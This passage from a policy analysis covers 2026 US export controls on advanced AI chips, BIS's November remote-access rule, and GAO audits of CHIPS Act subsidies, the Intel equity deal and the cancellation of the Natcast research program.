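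BIS says there was never a gap and that it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023. Some administration officials privately disagreed, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by Tech Times. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that Commerce had partially suspended the controls, and that its willingness to let operators keep their chips suggests American companies had sold to Chinese firms illicitly. Warren took a similar view, and in July she used the Export Control Reform Act to demand documents from BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, about what the Senate Banking Committee (2026) called loopholes created by the attempted rescission.

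BIS has the better argument about the law. The requirement stayed in the regulations, and GAO's decision supports the view that a press release could not remove it. The critics are more persuasive about what companies could reasonably have understood. BIS says in the guidance that it had received questions about whether it was still enforcing the requirement, and it took more than a year after the press release to answer them publicly. Two and a half weeks earlier, GAO had also described the policy as applying to all parties subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, with no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

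It is much less clear how many chips Chinese firms bought this way. FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, but acknowledges that nobody knows the number. American and local companies were building data centers there too, so the orders alone don't show how many chips went to Chinese firms. Letting operators keep their chips is also weak evidence of illegal sales, since BIS may have wanted to avoid shutting down data centers while it worked out who owned what.

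### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS will have to administer it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

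The repeal is partial. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that BIS removed the worldwide licensing system, the controls on model weights and several license exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing, and it still applies its controls worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

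The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement excludes companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. For other buyers in those countries, an exporter can no longer avoid applying for a license by claiming not to know that the buyer has a Chinese parent.

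The controls on remote access address Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in someone else's data center instead of owning them. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries.

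BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could still approve much of this business.

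Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims BIS makes in the rule about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable." Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to contest those claims. The repeal also doesn't settle what happens to companies that ignored the AI Diffusion Rule during the 18 months between its first compliance date and its removal.

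As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record that Commerce submitted the November rule to Congress, and GAO does not appear to have reported on it. Unlike the press release, the November rule is plainly a rule, so Commerce would have little basis for not submitting it. But senators who want to restore the AI Diffusion Rule would face an awkward choice, because a resolution of disapproval would strike down the whole November rule, including the new controls on remote access and on exports to the five countries.

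## CHIPS Act money: factory milestones and canceled research

GAO audits chip subsidies separately from export controls, although Commerce officials describe the two as one policy. Congress authorized the subsidies in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 and funded them through the CHIPS Act of 2022. The CHIPS Act gave Commerce $39 billion for the incentives program, which funds chip factories, materials and equipment in the United States, and $11 billion for research and development.

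The 2021 act also requires GAO to issue a series of reports on the incentives program. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) (GAO-26-107882), published in December, covers awards through July 2025 and makes no recommendations. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) (GAO-26-109121), published in August, updates the figures and adds the research programs, where GAO found much more to criticize.

### How Commerce chose the factories

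By July 2025, Commerce had chosen 40 projects at 19 companies from 103 applications. It awarded $30.9 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans. Four companies (TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung) received 84 percent of the total.

Commerce officials judged applications on six criteria: economic and national security, commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce plans, and broader effects such as community investment. They gave the most weight to security, which included an applicant's foreign ties and whether a project could reduce reliance on Chinese goods because the applicant's competitors were in China. GAO describes the process but does not judge whether Commerce picked the best projects.

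To set each award's size, officials estimated how much profit a company would need before it would invest its own money, after counting tax credits and state subsidies. The awards covered 4.6 to 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital spending, with a median of 14.2 percent. The federal tax credit for chip factories, now 35 percent of qualifying investment, can be worth more than the award.

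This method gives companies a reason to understate their expected profits. To encourage honest forecasts, Commerce negotiated "upside sharing" agreements for 27 of the 40 projects. These agreements require a company to pay the government part of any profit above a threshold. Commerce set the thresholds well above projected profits and generally didn't expect to collect anything.

It is harder to tell which factories companies would have built without subsidies. The only project that Commerce had certified as complete by July 2025 was TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, which received a $2.9 billion award. TSMC had started building it before the CHIPS Act passed, but the subsidy could still have made a difference, because companies may have acted in expectation of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) cites a National Bureau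 of Economic Research working paper that found chip companies hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021.

### The connection to AI chips

GAO calls leading-edge manufacturing fundamental to emerging technologies such as AI. Fifteen of the 40 projects were for leading-edge logic chips, which process data. These projects account for about 59 percent of the award money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commerce estimates that they will raise the US share of world production of leading-edge logic chips from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. That estimate includes chips for phones and ordinary computers as well as AI, and reaching 20 percent depends on companies finishing the factories.

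Some of the money also supports advanced packaging, techniques for connecting chips so they communicate faster. Packaging matters more to performance now that chips are harder to shrink. Two of the funded projects are explicitly for AI: Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona and SK hynix's plant in Indiana, which will package advanced memory.

Neither GAO report estimates how many AI chips the factories will make or how they will affect the American lead over China. The nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 have a weaker connection to AI. Five belong to USA Rare Earth, which plans a mine and processing facility and will expand its metal and magnet production. The other four are a metal refinery, a magnet factory, and two projects involving power semiconductors, which control electric current rather than process data.

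### Three dates and 24 milestones

With those additions, Commerce had funded 49 projects at 24 companies as of July 15, 2026. It divides each project into milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The agreements use three kinds of date:

- The anticipated completion date is when the company expects to reach a milestone. Missing it doesn't cost the company its payment.
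- The due date is the deadline for reaching a milestone and still getting paid for it.
- The clawback date is the deadline for the whole project. If the company misses it, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

By April 2026, 11 companies had received payments for completing 24 milestones. The companies met all the due dates and about half of the anticipated dates. Another 125 milestones were in progress. Nine of these were past their anticipated dates, but none was past its due date. These figures exclude Intel and the seven projects that Commerce funded after GAO's April cutoff.

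The perfect record on due dates is less impressive given that four of the 24 completed milestones had no due date and that a company doesn't count as late if it renegotiates a deadline in time. One company moved all three kinds of date for two projects, which it now expects to finish two years later than it first agreed. It told GAO that it wanted to add another project that it could bring into operation sooner. GAO doesn't name the company, but it may be Micron, which in November 2025 delayed the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to 2030.

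The milestone record is therefore better evidence that Commerce has enforced its payment terms than that the factories are on their original schedules. The Congressional Research Service attributes delays to factors including late federal awards, environmental reviews, weak customer demand and a shortage of workers who can install chipmaking equipment. Strong demand can also speed up construction. TSMC reportedly moved up production at its second Phoenix factory from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited AI-related orders.

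### Why GAO left Intel out

Intel had a $7.865 billion award for six projects. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government a 9.9 percent stake. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing dated August 22, the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.695 billion was the unpaid part of the factory award. The other $3.175 billion was for Secure Enclave, a separate program that Congress funded from the same $39 billion to supply chips to the military and intelligence agencies. Intel had already won both sums as grants, subject to conditions, so the government received the shares for money it had largely promised.

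Commerce dropped most of its conditions on Intel's factory money. Intel reported in a second filing, its *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, that the amended agreement removed the remaining milestones, the profit-sharing terms and any workforce requirements that the law didn't impose. Intel still can't use the money for dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities.

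Commerce also agreed to treat the six projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel certified that it had, and Commerce then considered all six complete. The original award included $1.5 billion for one of them, a factory in Ohio. Intel had said in February 2025 that the factory would open in 2030 instead of 2026, and in July that it might cancel it if it couldn't find more customers. Intel was still building the factory in June 2026. GAO excluded Intel from the milestone count because of these unusual terms, and counting its projects as finished would have made the results misleading.

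Commerce's Intel shares have been a good investment so far. They were worth $8.9 billion at the time of the agreement and $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, although the later figure appears to include shares that Intel placed in escrow until it receives the Secure Enclave payments. But the gain doesn't replace the leverage that Commerce gave up. Under the old terms, Commerce could withhold money until Intel finished a stage of construction, while as a shareholder it generally has to vote as Intel's board recommends.

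The deal gave Commerce one new form of leverage, a warrant to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each if Intel's ownership of its contract manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the business but doesn't require Intel to finish a factory. Intel also warned investors that the courts, Congress or the executive branch could later decide that the deal was unauthorized.

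### What Commerce has paid, and how it guards against fraud

By April 2026, Commerce had paid out 42 percent of the program's direct funding awards, but excluding Intel, the share was about 22 percent.

| | Awarded | Paid by April 2026 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | $31.2 billion | $13.1 billion | 42% |
| Intel | $7.865 billion | $7.865 billion | 100% |
| All other companies | $23.3 billion | $5.2 billion | 22% |

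Intel also accounts for most of the recent growth in total payments, which rose by $7.1 billion between July 2025 and April 2026. Its accelerated payment made up $5.695 billion of that increase. GAO puts total awards at $31.2 billion in April 2026, $31.5 billion in the report's summary and $31.7 billion in mid-July. Commerce was still making awards during those months, and the differences are too small to affect the comparison.

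GAO compared the 24 milestone payments with the amounts stated in the agreements. Eighteen matched, one was $9 million higher, and five were lower by an average of $15.4 million. The agreements allow such adjustments when a company's costs change.

GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025) (GAO-26-107444), a separate audit released in January 2026, examined fraud controls in five federal programs. The CHIPS program had documented procedures for eight of the nine practices GAO looked for, including fraud risk assessments and an antifraud strategy. Only one other program did better. The CHIPS program lacked documented procedures for considering recovery audits, which review payment records to find overpayments. Commerce officials had thought such audits took place only after someone had identified fraud.

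Commerce disagreed with GAO's recommendation to document that it had considered recovery audits. It said it considered them periodically and had found no area where they would be cost-effective. In June 2026, Commerce told GAO that it had recorded its decision not to use them in a memorandum dated August 29, 2025, and GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented. One of Commerce's reasons for not using the audits was that they would be premature, but it had paid Intel $5.695 billion two days before the memorandum's date.

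GAO checked whether the agencies had written procedures, not whether they followed them, and it based part of its CHIPS review on documents from before the awards. The good result is evidence that the system is well designed, but not that the payments since then have been free of fraud or error.

### The end of Natcast

Commerce has canceled $7.8 billion in research awards, most of the $11 billion that Congress provided. Of the canceled money, $7.4 billion was an award to Natcast, a nonprofit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a research consortium that the law requires Commerce to establish. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and academic institutions. It had also awarded $825 million for a New York facility to research extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very small features on chips.

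On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the previous administration had established Natcast in violation of the Government Corporation Control Act (Lutnick, 2025). The act bars an agency from creating a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorized it. Commerce treated Natcast's agreement as void.

Private individuals had incorporated Natcast, but the Department of Justice (2025) concluded in a September opinion that Commerce had "exercised undue control" over them. It also found that the CHIPS Act didn't specifically authorize a private corporation to oversee the center. Natcast (2025) told its members that Congress had authorized the NSTC as a public-private consortium. That is true, but a consortium doesn't have to be run by a corporation that the agency created. The Justice Department's position is also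 open to some doubt, because the department had earlier advised Commerce that creating Natcast was lawful, though it said it had since found errors in that reasoning. GAO reports the dispute without taking a side.

If the legal argument is right, Commerce had to replace Natcast, but that doesn't explain why it had no detailed replacement plan or why it canceled other awards. In December 2025 Commerce ended a $285 million award for an institute that would have developed virtual models of chip production, and officials told GAO that the award didn't fit the administration's priorities.

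Commerce also ended one of three $100 million awards in the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program. Another recipient kept completing milestones after May 2025 but received no further payments, and it stopped work in February 2026. In July, Commerce was still deciding what to do with the two remaining awards.

Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had gone to third parties for closeout costs such as leases. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were also lost because of the change. By GAO's count, Commerce has spent $506.8 million of the $11 billion, about 5 percent. More than two thirds of that went to research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where 64 projects on measurement and standards continue.

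### New awards and an incomplete plan

Commerce now plans to make most of its research awards through a single solicitation, which it issued in September 2025. Zhang (2025), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, described Commerce's plans for the NSTC money as a "venture-capital approach." The solicitation lists AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as areas of particular interest, and Commerce may require a financial return.

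Since then Commerce has awarded $900 million to three companies, all of which will give the department equity. SandboxAQ will receive $500 million to use AI to find new chipmaking materials, I-Pulse $250 million to develop chips for harsh environments, and xLight $150 million to develop a light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Commerce has also announced nine preliminary awards totaling about $2 billion for quantum computing and seven totaling $874 million for the computing supply chain.

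GAO objects that Commerce hasn't explained how, if at all, the three awards and the quantum awards fit the research programs that Congress created. It doesn't object to the equity itself. Some of the awards might fit, such as the xLight project, which concerns the same technology as the New York facility that lost its funding, but investments in separate companies don't create a consortium with shared laboratories.

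In April 2026 Commerce issued a new charter for the NSTC, under which it will run the center itself. GAO compared Commerce's efforts with each requirement in the law.

| What the law requires | What Commerce had done by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Establish the center with the Secretary of Defense | Named the Defense Department as a member but had not yet engaged with it |
| Run it as a consortium with companies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Named all of them as members but had not yet engaged with the two agencies |
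| Align its research with the national microelectronics strategy | Left the strategy out of the charter |
| Conduct research and prototyping in four technical areas | Stated in the solicitation that projects may cover all four |
| Set up an investment fund with the private sector | Allowed for investments in companies, but without consulting the private sector or setting a timeline for involving it |
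| Work with agencies, companies and universities to expand academic programs | Stated in the charter that it would, but had no details and had not begun |

GAO recommended that Commerce write a detailed plan and timeline for meeting the NSTC requirements. It also recommended that Commerce either proceed promptly with the two remaining packaging awards or plan another way to meet the packaging program's requirements. Finally, it recommended that Commerce plan how and when to reestablish the Industrial Advisory Committee, a legally required group of outside experts that Commerce allowed to lapse in November 2025.

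Commerce agreed with all three recommendations and said it would set up a new committee. GAO lists them as open and wants Commerce to carry them out by August 2027. Commerce's agreement is only a modest reason for optimism, because it also agreed with GAO's export licensing recommendations and then declined to respond further.
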